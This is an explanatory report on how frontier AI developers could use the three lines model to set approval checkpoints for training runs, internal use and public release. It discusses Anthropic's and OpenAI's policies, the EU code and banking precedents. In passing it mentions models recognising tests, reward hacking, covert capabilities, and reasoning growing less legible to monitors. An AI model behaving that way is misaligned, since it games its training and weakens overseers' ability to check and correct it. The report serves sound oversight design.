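# Three-lines checkpoints on AI training runs, internal deployment and public release

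## The three lines model and the decisions it can be attached to

The three lines model divides risk work inside an organisation among three groups. The first line is the people who build and run something, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal auditors, who answer to the board rather than to management and independently check whether the other two lines are doing their jobs. Banks and other listed companies have used the model for about twenty years, mostly under its older name, the three lines of defense.

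A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Some of its decisions are expensive or impossible to reverse, such as starting a training run that uses an enormous amount of computing power, giving the resulting model to its own staff and software agents, and later releasing it to the public. A checkpoint stops one such decision from proceeding until someone has reviewed specified evidence and a named person has given approval. Applying the three lines to checkpoints means working out, for each decision, who owns the risk, who challenges the owner and who later tests whether the challenge was real. No published proposal does this from end to end. The parts exist in company policies, law, audit practice and incident records, and any complete scheme has to be pieced together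 from them.

### The 2020 version of the model

The model's origins are unclear. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, says it was probably first mentioned explicitly in 2003 and became popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when supervisors began recommending it to banks. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) rewrote the model in 2020 and dropped "defense" from its name. In the IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, a survey of more than 3,000 audit and risk professionals in late 2025, 72% said their organisation used the model to define second- and third-line roles. Good evidence that the model reduces risk is still lacking.

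The 2020 text describes three actors. The governing body, usually a board of directors, answers to stakeholders, decides how much risk the organisation will accept, and gives management authority and money. Management runs the organisation and holds both the first-line and second-line roles. Internal audit is separate from management. External assurance providers, such as outside auditors, can add to what the board learns from inside the organisation.

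Information reaches the board by two separate routes. Management reports on planned, actual and expected results and the risks attached to them. The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, reports on whether management's controls are sound and work as intended. To protect the second route, the board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and its resources, and meets with the executive without managers present. Auditors and managers still talk to each other constantly, and the IIA states explicitly that independence does not mean isolation.

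A second-line chief risk officer may report directly to the board, and some regulators insist on it, but the IIA holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management". *The Three Lines Model*, an explanatory guide from the IIA, makes the same point more bluntly, saying that once second-line staff set limits or make policy, they are "in the kitchen making sausages". A risk officer who approves a launch at a checkpoint has therefore taken a management decision, and the board cannot treat that officer's later account of the launch as independent assurance.

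The IIA says that all the roles operate at the same time. It rejects the common reading of the numbering as a sequence, in which a proposal passes from the first line to the second and then to the third. The diagram is also not an organisation chart, since one person can hold a first-line role in one matter and a second-line role in another, which is important for AI developers.

The IIA has since revised its guidance. Its *Statements of Position* include a new text on the model, dated 8 July 2026 and written mainly for boards. IIA Nederland's *The IIA publishes updated Statements of Position* (2026) mentions a new diagram that replaces the old one. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the same division of roles, with the same three lines and the same ban on internal audit taking over management's decisions.

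### Reviewing a decision and auditing the process behind it

In an invented example, a product team wants its AI assistant to read and send users' email. The team is the first line, so it builds the feature, tests it, and writes down what could go wrong, including the chance that a hostile message tricks the assistant into forwarding private correspondence. A risk specialist from the second line reads the results and notices that the team tested only English messages and never hid instructions in an attachment. The specialist asks for tests that cover both gaps and recommends a limit on how many messages the assistant can send in an hour. The team runs the tests, accepts the limit, and launches the feature.

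Internal audit has no vote in any of these decisions. Some months later, an auditor picks a dozen launches, including this one, and checks the records to see whether the tests finished before the approval, whether the team shipped the version it had tested, and whether anything changed when specialists objected. The auditor reports the findings to the board.

The auditor needs different evidence from the specialist, because the specialist was judging one launch and the auditor was judging whether the company's way of deciding launches deserves trust. A poor process can produce a good decision by luck, and only a review of many decisions will reveal this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives several tests suited to the auditor's question. An auditor can search board and committee minutes for deployments that went ahead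 despite unresolved safety concerns, look for documented occasions when the safety framework halted or substantially changed a decision, and use cryptographic checks to confirm that the model in production is the one the evaluators examined.

Timing does not distinguish the two activities. Schuett suggests that the third line could commission a red team, a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses, both before and after a model's deployment. The red team would check whether the first two lines had missed any risks. Gomez and colleagues go further and describe audits of a model's own behaviour as directly gating releases. That fits poorly with the 2020 model. The IIA protects auditors' independence by keeping them out of management's decisions and by having them decline to give assurance on work for which they are, or recently were, responsible. An audit finding can inform a release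 decision without compromising that independence, but if release requires the auditor's consent, the company needs somebody else to audit its releases. This kind of overlap is common. In the IIA survey, 32% of respondents said that their head of internal audit also had some second-line duties.

People outside corporate governance use "internal audit" for any check that a company's own employees carry out, as Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. In the three lines model, the term means a particular unit that reports to the board, so a developer may have no internal audit even if its safety researchers test every model thoroughly.

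### Schuett's assignment of the lines to AI companies

Schuett's 2022 article remains the main attempt to adapt the three lines model to AI developers. It distinguishes large technology companies, such as Google and Microsoft, from research labs that were medium-sized at the time, such as DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Line | Large technology company | Research lab | Senior person accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
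| First | Managers of individual AI products | Research leads in charge of individual projects | Chief technology officer or chief scientific officer |
| Second | Existing risk team with a wider remit; legal and compliance staff | New risk team, or people in other teams who take on the task; legal and compliance staff | Chief risk officer; chief compliance or legal officer for legal support |
| Third | Sub-team or individuals within the existing internal audit team | New internal audit team, or at least one person with the role | Chief audit executive |

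Schuett advises against splitting ultimate first-line responsibility between several executives, because sharing it dilutes it. Lawyers belong to the second line if they only advise, and to the first if they are responsible for ensuring compliance. Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams, whose members rarely regard risk management as their job. But this could worsen one of the model's known weaknesses, also listed by Schuett, which is that second-line staff may lack the skill to challenge the first line. At an AI developer, the people best able to question a dangerous-capability test are likely to work in technical safety.

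The scheme assigns lines to teams rather than naming an owner, a challenger and an auditor for each decision, such as the start of a training run. But a team's role can change with the decision. Safety researchers who built the filter that blocks weapons questions own part of the risk when the company releases a model behind that filter, so they are poorly placed to review that release. The same researchers may be good reviewers of a training run that they did not design.

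Real job titles can also leave it unclear which line someone belongs to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on risk governance and found a median of 20%. Eight of the twelve scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit of AI risk. Anthropic scored highest for having a risk officer because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but the assessors could not tell whether that officer belonged to the first line or the second. The officer may well belong to one line when approving a release and the other when advising on one.

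### The life of a frontier model

Gomez and colleagues sort audit evidence into five phases: governance and strategy, data governance, model development, pre-deployment evaluation, and post-deployment monitoring. Checkpoints need a finer division, because "model development" includes several decisions and the list has no separate phase for a company's internal use of its model.

The first stage is planning, when researchers choose the model's size, data and training method, often after small trial runs, and the company reserves chips for weeks or months. No new model exists yet that could harm anyone, but the company has already committed a good deal of money, and from then on a delay means idle machines and a missed schedule.

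In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, and often of images or other data, across a vast collection. The product is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Engineers save copies of the weights during the run, which they also call checkpoints, in an unrelated sense of the word. Because they can stop and later resume from a saved copy, they repeatedly choose whether to continue the run, even if nobody treats it as a choice. They cannot recover the computing time already used or recall weights that a thief has copied. Schuett points out that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, so the approval to start also rests on a forecast.

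After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or operating a computer, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Developers can repeat this many times on a single pretrained model, and each round can change what the model is able to do. Because a round is easier to start than a new pretraining run, a large gain in capability can build up through decisions that each looked minor. An approval given at the start of pretraining is therefore weak evidence about the model that emerges.

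Staff and internal agents may begin using a model well before outsiders see it, sometimes while training continues. Gomez and colleagues list misuse by insiders, theft, and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the dangers at this stage. The company can switch off access quickly, but it may be unable to undo what an agent with broad permissions has already deleted, altered or sent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that far less is known about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on external release.

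Limited outside access usually means access for a small group of testers or chosen customers. The developer can still withdraw the model, but it no longer sees everything that people do with it. Public release then takes one of two forms. The company can offer the model through its own product or programming interface and still withdraw it later, though withdrawal becomes harder as customers come to depend on the model. Or it can publish the weights for download, which permanently ends its ability to withdraw the model.

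Decisions continue after release, as developers add tools, loosen or tighten filters, retrain the model and open it to new groups of users. Any of these may be a material change, meaning one large enough that an earlier approval no longer covers it. Developers also have little time between decisions. Gomez and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold a year and that major releases come roughly every 110 days. At that rate, an auditor who examines release decisions once a year would typically find that three had already been made.

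### What a role chart leaves open

Suppose a developer has filled in every cell of Schuett's chart, and halfway through a training run a test finds the unfinished model far better at discovering software vulnerabilities than anyone had forecast. The research lead owns the risk, the chief risk officer may challenge the lead, and internal audit will examine the episode later. The chart doesn't specify whether the run continues while the lead and the risk officer argue, whether the risk officer's objection stops the run or is only recorded, which results both must have read, or who settles a disagreement. Schuett quotes an old complaint about the three lines model that applies here: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

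A company could also meet Commitment 8 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in full without having settled who must agree to its next training run. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, the commitment requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what a checkpoint requires. It asks developers to update their most important risk work, including risk limits and adversarial testing, whenever they make a go/no-go decision on a major stage of development or deployment, or on a major investment in either. To turn this into a checkpoint, a company still has to name the decision, the measurable event that triggers the review,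 and the person who must approve the decision.

Two company policies supply some of that detail. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger safeguards to the capabilities the company's models demonstrate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how OpenAI tests for capabilities that could cause severe harm and what safeguards it requires before deploying a model that has them.

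## Designing a checkpoint: who signs, who reviews and who can stop

A complete checkpoint has eight parts: a trigger, an evidence pack, the first line's statement of residual risk, a second-line review, a decision, conditions, an expiry date and a written record. Company policies, the EU code of practice and banking rules each supply some of them.

### From the trigger to the written record

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new coding model to all its paying customers. An internal test has shown that the model finds serious software flaws its predecessor missed.

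The trigger is the event that makes the checkpoint apply. It should be measurable, because a product team that decides for itself whether a launch is "significant" has an obvious reason to decide that it isn't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists useful candidates in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on the EU code. They include each doubling of effective compute (a measure that counts efficiency gains as well as raw computing power), the end of each post-training phase, access for new teams, and new tools for the model. METR proposes lighter tests at these points, some of them automated, and a full risk assessment before release and whenever the model or its use changes materially. For the coding model, the trigger for a full checkpoint could be its score on the flaw-finding test or the move from a few hundred testers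 to every customer.

Companies also rewrite their triggers. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows new thresholds for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and for automated AI research in July. Anthropic said it had found the research threshold difficult to define in practice. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that rules must sometimes loosen but wants a much higher bar for changes that respond to a pending event. A company could address that concern by freezing the trigger for any decision already under way.

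The evidence pack contains the test results, a description of the safeguards and how they stood up to attack, and the exact model version tested. It should also list what could be wrong with the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a limitations section of this kind in its chapter on misaligned models. Two of its entries are that models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. The same chapter includes a review of the risk assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Such a review may produce useful criticism, but nobody should count it as independent.

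The pack should also include raw material from the evaluations. METR reads the EU code as requiring at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which let a reviewer see whether a low score reflects a real inability or a broken test. Under another sensible METR rule, a developer that searches for a qualified outside evaluator and finds none must treat its risk estimate as more uncertain and widen its safety margin, which makes approval harder.

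Next, the first line states the residual risk. The head of product writes, under their own name, what could still go wrong with the safeguards working and why the launch is worth it. For the coding model, they might acknowledge that a skilled attacker could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, and estimate how quickly monitoring would catch this. "Residual risk is low" would be much less useful, because nobody could later show it was wrong. METR also has the developer describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Those conditions can then become the limits of the approval.

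Second-line reviewers read the pack, ask for further tests and write their own conclusion. They look for errors in method, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, which is also what Anthropic asks for in internal feedback on its risk reports. The reviewers' objections should reach the person who decides in the reviewers' own words, because a head of product who summarises them can easily make a serious doubt sound like a minor reservation.

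A named person then decides whether to proceed, proceed with conditions, wait or refuse. Each condition needs an owner and a way to check it. "The team will monitor for misuse" is too vague to check. "Only verified security professionals may use the flaw-finding feature" works if an engineer has to enforce it and a reviewer can inspect the access list.

An approval should lapse on a set date or at the next material change, whichever comes first. A fixed date has drawbacks. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, in the first year of its policy, it finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It reported that the delay had improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That may well have been the right choice, but it also shows why a company should decide in advance what happens when an approval runs out. For a released model,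 the options include keeping it available during a new review, limiting its use more tightly, or withdrawing it.

The checkpoint's written record identifies the version, the evidence, the people who agreed and those who objected, the conditions and the expiry date. Sharma (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that any override of a pause should name the person who made it and give the reasons before release. Reasons written afterwards may be influenced by how the launch went.

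### Advice, required agreement and veto

If the second-line reviewer thinks the coding model's filters are too weak and the head of product disagrees, the outcome depends on what power the company has given the reviewer.

If the reviewer can only advise, the head of product may launch despite a recorded objection. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has roughly this role. Advice fits the three lines model well, because the first line still owns the risk and cannot later blame a reviewer for approving it. It is also quick, and reviewers may speak more frankly when an objection does not by itself block a launch. The weakness is that commercial pressure can override sound objections, for example when the head of product has promised customers a date. The company can partly remedy this by requiring the head of product to answer each objection in writing and by sending any unresolved ones to the board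 before the launch.

When agreement is required, the launch waits until both the owner and the reviewer sign. It can't proceed if the reviewer doesn't respond, so the owner has to bring the evidence to the reviewer. This prevents a busy reviewer from missing a launch. But the reviewer gives up some independence by signing, and each signer may check less carefully because the other is also checking. A reviewer who sees the same team every month may accept a weak condition to keep the team's goodwill for a more serious dispute later. If the owner and reviewer cannot agree, the dispute usually goes to their shared superior, often the chief executive. If that person has already promised the launch date, the reviewer's refusal only delays the launch.

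A reviewer with a veto can stop the launch, and only a body above management, such as a board committee, can restart it. This comes closest to answering Sharma's question of whether a delay can stand if the chief executive objects. The people who oversee the chief executive also see any override.

A veto is a drastic step, and a reviewer who fears for their career may never use one. Board members may lack the technical knowledge to judge a dispute over a veto and rely on management's explanation instead. Teams that fear a veto also have a reason to hide bad news from the reviewer or play it down. Mandatory pauses created a similar incentive. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because reaching a capability threshold could bring costly safeguards or a halt, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached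 it.

A reviewer with a veto also has little real power to stop a launch if the delay would cause a financial crisis. Sharma suggests that, before a board approves a launch, the chief financial officer should model a 90-day delay, including continuing computing bills, obligations to customers, and the effect on cash and pay. Sharma offers the figure as a stress test rather than a standard. Sharma also wants clear consequences for managers who bypass a safeguard, starting with prompt escalation to the responsible board committee.

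Evidence comparing these powers at AI developers is lacking, so the choice between them rests on reasoning. They differ in what happens if the reviewer stays silent and in who can overrule the reviewer, and a company can decide each separately. For a step it cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, it makes sense to treat silence as a no and to let only the board overrule an objection. Advice from the reviewer may be enough for a small change that the company can undo within minutes.

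### Why internal audit should not sign

Internal audit should hold none of these powers, because it would later have to audit its own decisions. If a launch went badly, the auditors would have to criticise their own judgement to report honestly.

Before a launch, the auditor can still check whether the required tests finished, whether the named reviewers saw the final evidence pack, and whether the objections reached the decision-maker unedited. The auditor then writes a factual note, such as "two of the nine required tests are missing", without giving an opinion on whether the model is safe enough. The decision-maker may proceed without closing the gap, but the note stays in the record and goes to the board.

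If every launch has to wait for a note from the auditor reporting no problems, teams will start to treat the note as permission, and the auditor will come under pressure to provide it. It is better for second-line staff to check every pack for completeness while the auditor examines a few live decisions, chosen without warning.

An auditor who sees a disaster coming has no vote, but can call the chair of the board's risk committee the same day, and the board can stop the launch. The people responsible for the decision then make it after hearing the auditor's warning.

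After the launch, the auditor should also use its sample of finished decisions to check whether teams kept to their conditions. Outside organisations that take part in approvals face the same conflict. In METR's example, a governance board and a third-party organisation both approve a safety case before the company internally deploys a model that can do substantial AI research. The third party's approval could be a valuable barrier, but the developer would then need a different outsider to audit the decision.

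### Precedents from banking

Banks have used similar checkpoints for years. The European Banking Authority writes common standards for bank supervision in the EU. Under the 2021 version of its internal governance guidelines, a bank should have a board-approved policy for new products and significant changes to existing ones. Risk and compliance staff take part in the approval. They assess the risks under several scenarios and whether the bank can manage them.

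Two details are especially useful for an AI developer because many disputes about a launch would concern them. First, the bank's risk staff can require a change to go through the formal process, so the product team does not have the final say on whether the change is significant. Second, if a bank gives its head of risk a veto over decisions made below the board, it must define the veto's scope, how it can be appealed and the board's role.

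In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on the quantitative models that banks use for tasks such as estimating loan losses. It called for people who had not built a model to validate it before the bank used it. The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who have the incentive to look for faults, the competence to find them and the influence to get them fixed. If validation revealed serious deficiencies, the bank was to withhold the model or tightly limit its use until it had dealt with them. Internal audit was to assess whether this process worked, without repeating the validation.

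The test of incentive, competence and influence transfers well to AI. A safety researcher may have the competence to challenge a launch but lack the influence, while a chief risk officer who came from banking may have the opposite problem. Validation provides less confidence in AI than in banking, because a bank can compare its model's forecasts with the losses that follow, often over many years and thousands of loans, and an AI developer has no comparable record for a rare catastrophe. Regulators had begun to revisit the European and American texts by late 2025, so a checkpoint's designer should check which version is in force before relying on the wording.

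### The EU code's responsibilities and acceptance rule

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. In METR's example, a board committee or independent council has oversight. The heads of research and product have ownership, and may delegate parts of it to the managers below them. A chief risk officer, or another executive who does not run the risky business, provides support and monitoring. A chief audit executive or equivalent provides assurance to the board, with outside help where appropriate.

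The four roles closely match the three lines model. The first line has ownership, the second provides support and monitoring, and the third provides assurance, with the board above them. The job titles are METR's suggestions, though, and its example includes internal assurance providers only "if available". A company that has filled all four roles still has to choose among advice, required agreement and a veto.

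As METR describes it, the code also requires the developer to define risk tiers in advance and determine which tier a model has reached. The developer must then judge whether each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, with a safety margin for weak tests and unreliable safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, or may soon become so, the developer must not proceed until further safeguards have made it acceptable, and must then assess the risk again. If the model is already on the market, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary.

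This rule applies to all three main decisions because it covers development and use as well as release. It is also stricter than a duty to consider the risks, because it attaches a consequence to the result. But the developer sets much of the standard it must meet. A model reaches METR's sample tier for cyberattacks when it can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Another company could set a different threshold, and METR notes that the code does not prescribe a particular method for judging the overall risk.

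A developer can also run fewer tests and do less outside evaluation for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. To qualify, the developer must find no materially different risk scenarios, equal or lower scores on relevant tests, and no other known difference that would materially raise the risk. A second-line reviewer should have to agree that the model qualifies, because otherwise the product team regains control over whether its launch gets a full assessment.

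### Anthropic's approval chain

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains one of the more specific published approval procedures. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version listed when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

Anthropic's internal experts assess the risks and draft a risk report. Other staff then look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually seeks comments from trusted outsiders. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together make the final judgement on the risk assessment and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect most of the board.

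The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. But both must explicitly approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger given the risks that other companies' models already pose.

This argument deserves more scrutiny, since every developer in a race could use it to justify the next step, but it is a weak trigger. It depends on how people characterise their own reasoning, and version 3.4 does not assign anyone outside management to decide what counts as a "major role". Sharma asks who makes sure that the company obtains the required approvals before it proceeds, and how management, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement. Williams and Freund suggest a simpler trigger, which would require the board to sign off on any model above a certain capability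 level. The company would still run the tests, but a reviewer could check a score more easily than how much an argument influenced a decision.

The chain also follows the schedule of Anthropic's risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require the full approval chain for that analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer has a separate duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. The officer's approval may therefore be the most important control in the policy for a particular launch.

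The officer is best described as a manager who holds second-line duties and part of the power to approve deployments. Approving deployments together with the chief executive is a management decision, while interpreting the policy, checking major contracts against it and handling reports of noncompliance are typical second-line work. The choice of person can blur the distinction further. Jared Kaplan took on the role in 2024 while serving as Anthropic's chief science officer, a post that is accountable for the first line in Schuett's chart. Because the officer helps approve deployments, the officer cannot also be the main independent challenger of those approvals.

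Anthropic has dealt with some of this conflict. Staff can report noncompliance to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and at least one board member receives any report about the officer's conduct. But the officer still interprets the rules, approves decisions under them and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to them. The board approves those changes in consultation with the trust. The officer and the chief executive must both make the final judgement, but the policy contains no procedure for when they disagree. The policy would be stronger if it named a second-line reviewer who has no part in the approval and can go directly to the board.

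The policy does not mention an internal audit function. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy and, about once a year, an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The outside review resembles third-line work, but because it leaves out "substantive outcomes", a reviewer could confirm that every report reached the right people without asking whether the objections in it deserved a better answer.

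Outside experts can also review a risk report's reasoning. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to arrange such a review whenever the trust requests it, though Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not do so for the August 2026 report. Without a request, Anthropic must arrange a review only if the report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Even then, the reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their criticism could arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

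The trust's approval is also less final than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as allowing the founders, together with employees, to overrule the trust. That would weaken a veto that only the trust can lift, because the people it restrains could overrule the trust. Outside shareholders have limited means to defend the trust because, by Sharma's account, they can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year.

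Anthropic's procedure also differs from the EU code in what happens when the risk is too high. Williams and Freund point out that the February 2026 rewrite removed language implying that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The company still promises to delay in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In other cases, its leaders may acknowledge a high risk, explain why they think the benefits justify it, and proceed. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents. A developer that copied only this approval chain would know who decides but would have no general rule requiring them to refuse when the risk is too high.

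### Each line's task at the three main decisions

The table below illustrates one possible scheme that combines the parts described above. No company or regulator has adopted the whole scheme. In it, the second line must agree to each decision, and only a board committee can overrule its refusal.

| Decision | First line | Second line | Third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a large training run | The research lead forecasts the model's capabilities, states the residual risk and names the test results that would pause the run. | Risk staff and researchers from outside the project challenge the forecast, then agree to the run or refuse. | Internal audit checks that the approval came before the start and later examines how the team handled any pause point. |
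| Let staff and internal agents use a new model | The head of the team that will deploy the model lists the users, tools and permissions and states what an agent could damage. | Security and risk staff test the access limits and monitoring, set conditions and agree or refuse. | Internal audit checks that actual access matches the approval and later samples any extensions of it. |
| Release a model to the public | The head of product submits the evidence pack for the exact version that customers will receive and states the residual risk. | Reviewers who did not build the safeguards challenge the tests, record their objections and agree or refuse. | Internal audit notes any missing steps before the launch and later checks conditions, overrides and expired approvals. |

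## Starting and continuing a large training run

When a research lead asks to start a large training run, reviewers must judge a model that does not exist yet. Company safety policies give them little guidance. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the policies typically schedule evaluations during training and before and after deployment, but not at the start of training. The risk processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so a model still in training can fall outside them. By contrast, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development.

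### What reviewers can know before a run

A developer can forecast fairly well how accurately the finished model will predict text. It trains a series of small models, plots how prediction error falls as computing power rises, and extends the curve to the planned size. Forecasts of particular skills are much less reliable, because a modest improvement in average prediction can coincide with a large change in what the model can do. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an early version of that policy, gives the example of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. It concludes that a model's risks could change within a threefold increase or less.

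Anthropic's testing method once required a sixfold buffer for this uncertainty. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect capabilities. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

Engineers can also use small models to rehearse the training method. If a small model learns to cheat on the planned exercises, they can fix those exercises before the large run. A rehearsal without cheating is less informative, because the larger model may find a way to cheat that the small one was not skilled enough to find.

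The security of the cluster, the linked computers that carry out the training, is easier to examine before training starts. Reviewers can check who can copy the weights and whether training programs can reach the internet, and they can have the strongest existing model attack the defences. A failed test at this stage delays the run but leaves no half-trained model. The evidence still weakens as training continues, because the new model may become better at attacking the defences than the model that tested them.

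Other facts emerge only during the run. The model may learn to recognise tests, or to earn high rewards without doing the intended work (reward hacking). Its written reasoning may also become less informative to the systems that monitor it. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by former OpenAI safety employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions this happening in models of the Astra class, which OpenAI was still developing in August 2026. Engineers also add data, exercises and tools while a run is under way.

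An approval to start should cover training only up to the first review. To continue past that review, the research lead needs a new approval based on tests of the partly trained model.

### Choosing what triggers a review

| Trigger | Where it works well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | Deciding which runs need approval before they start, since the company has to reserve the chips anyway | Better methods that let a smaller run produce a stronger model |
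| Compute relative to the last fully assessed model | Spacing reviews through a long pretraining run | Large gains from later training that uses little compute |
| Elapsed time | Catching many small changes that add up | Rapid progress between two dates |
| A capability result | Responding directly to a dangerous skill | Skills that nobody tested or that the model did not display |
| A new training environment or tool permission | Reviewing an exposure before it begins | Growing skill while permissions stay the same |

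Developers have disagreed about how much compute may grow between evaluations. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's early policy called for evaluations at least once per doubling of effective compute. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Its current policy has no compute trigger and relies mainly on the calendar schedule of its risk reports.

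A capability result is the trigger most directly tied to the danger, and OpenAI used one in August 2026. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company slowed Astra's development and told the news site it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities. With a trigger worded this way, inconclusive tests lead to more caution, whereas a trigger that required proof of danger would have let development continue at full speed. But somebody still has to run the tests, so a capability trigger needs a compute or calendar trigger to prompt them.

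*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity falls between a measure of compute and a measure of capability. It would reflect better training methods as well as extra computing power, which makes it attractive for pretraining, but it is a poor guide to whether a model has learned to break into a computer.

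A training run may use thousands of environments, too many to review each one fully. A company could instead list the tool permissions that change what a model can affect, such as running code, accessing the internet, holding passwords and communicating with other agents. It would then hold a review before giving a model in training any of these permissions for the first time.

In practice, a developer should combine these triggers and hold a review at whichever comes first.

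### An example with a fourfold trigger

Suppose training a company's last fully assessed model took 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. The company plans a new run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations, twenty times as many, and its policy requires a review at each fourfold increase. Reviews would take place at 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, and the run would end before reaching the next threshold, 6.4 × 10²⁷.

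If the run lasts 100 days at a steady pace, the reviews come on day 20 and day 80. Compute doesn't trigger any review in the 60 days between them. The last 20 days come after the final review, so the finished model will have used 25% more compute than the copy reviewers last examined.

A smaller multiple does not necessarily help at the end of the run. A threefold trigger brings reviews on days 15 and 45, with more than half the run still to come after the last one, while a twofold trigger brings them on days 10, 20, 40 and 80. Whatever multiple a company chooses, it should add a review when pretraining ends, before anyone trains the model further or gives it tools.

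These dates assume that an operation in the new run achieves as much as one in the old run. If better methods make each operation twice as productive, the run reaches the same levels of effective compute in half the time. The two reviews then move to days 10 and 40, which makes the second review 40 days earlier. Because the review dates depend on the efficiency estimate, and the research team will usually produce that estimate, second-line staff should check it before the run starts.

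If the first review takes two weeks and training continues, the run will have reached 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations by the time the reviewers finish, 70% more than the copy they assessed. The second review would end on day 94, when stopping could save only six days of computing. The company can stop the run for each review and pay for idle chips, or it can let pretraining continue while it withholds tools and delays reinforcement learning. The second option is reasonable when the main worry is what the model might do, but it doesn't protect against theft of the weights.

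A small delay can also remove a review. If the team tests a copy saved at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and counts the next fourfold increase from there, the second review falls at 2 × 10²⁷, the end of the run. The original approval should list the review points as fixed amounts of compute so that a delay in one review doesn't postpone the next.

### Why reinforcement learning weakens compute as a trigger

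Suppose the company finishes pretraining and adds a round of reinforcement learning that uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Total compute rises by 10%, to 2.2 × 10²⁷. The company could run 21 such rounds without reaching the next review at 6.4 × 10²⁷, even if the first round taught the model to find and exploit flaws in software.

The gain from a round depends heavily on the tasks, the grading and the tools. A round that rewards tidy prose can have very different results from one of equal size that rewards taking control of a server. Compute is also harder to count than in pretraining, because the model generates many attempts at each task, another model may grade them, and ordinary processors run the software used in the tasks. A policy has to specify which of these operations count towards the threshold, and to cover the case where several teams start from the same pretrained model and each stays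 below it.

Anthropic's 2024 rule addressed part of this problem by adding the six-month limit for post-training. Applying that limit doesn't require estimating compute, but six months is a long time when one round of post-training can change a model considerably.

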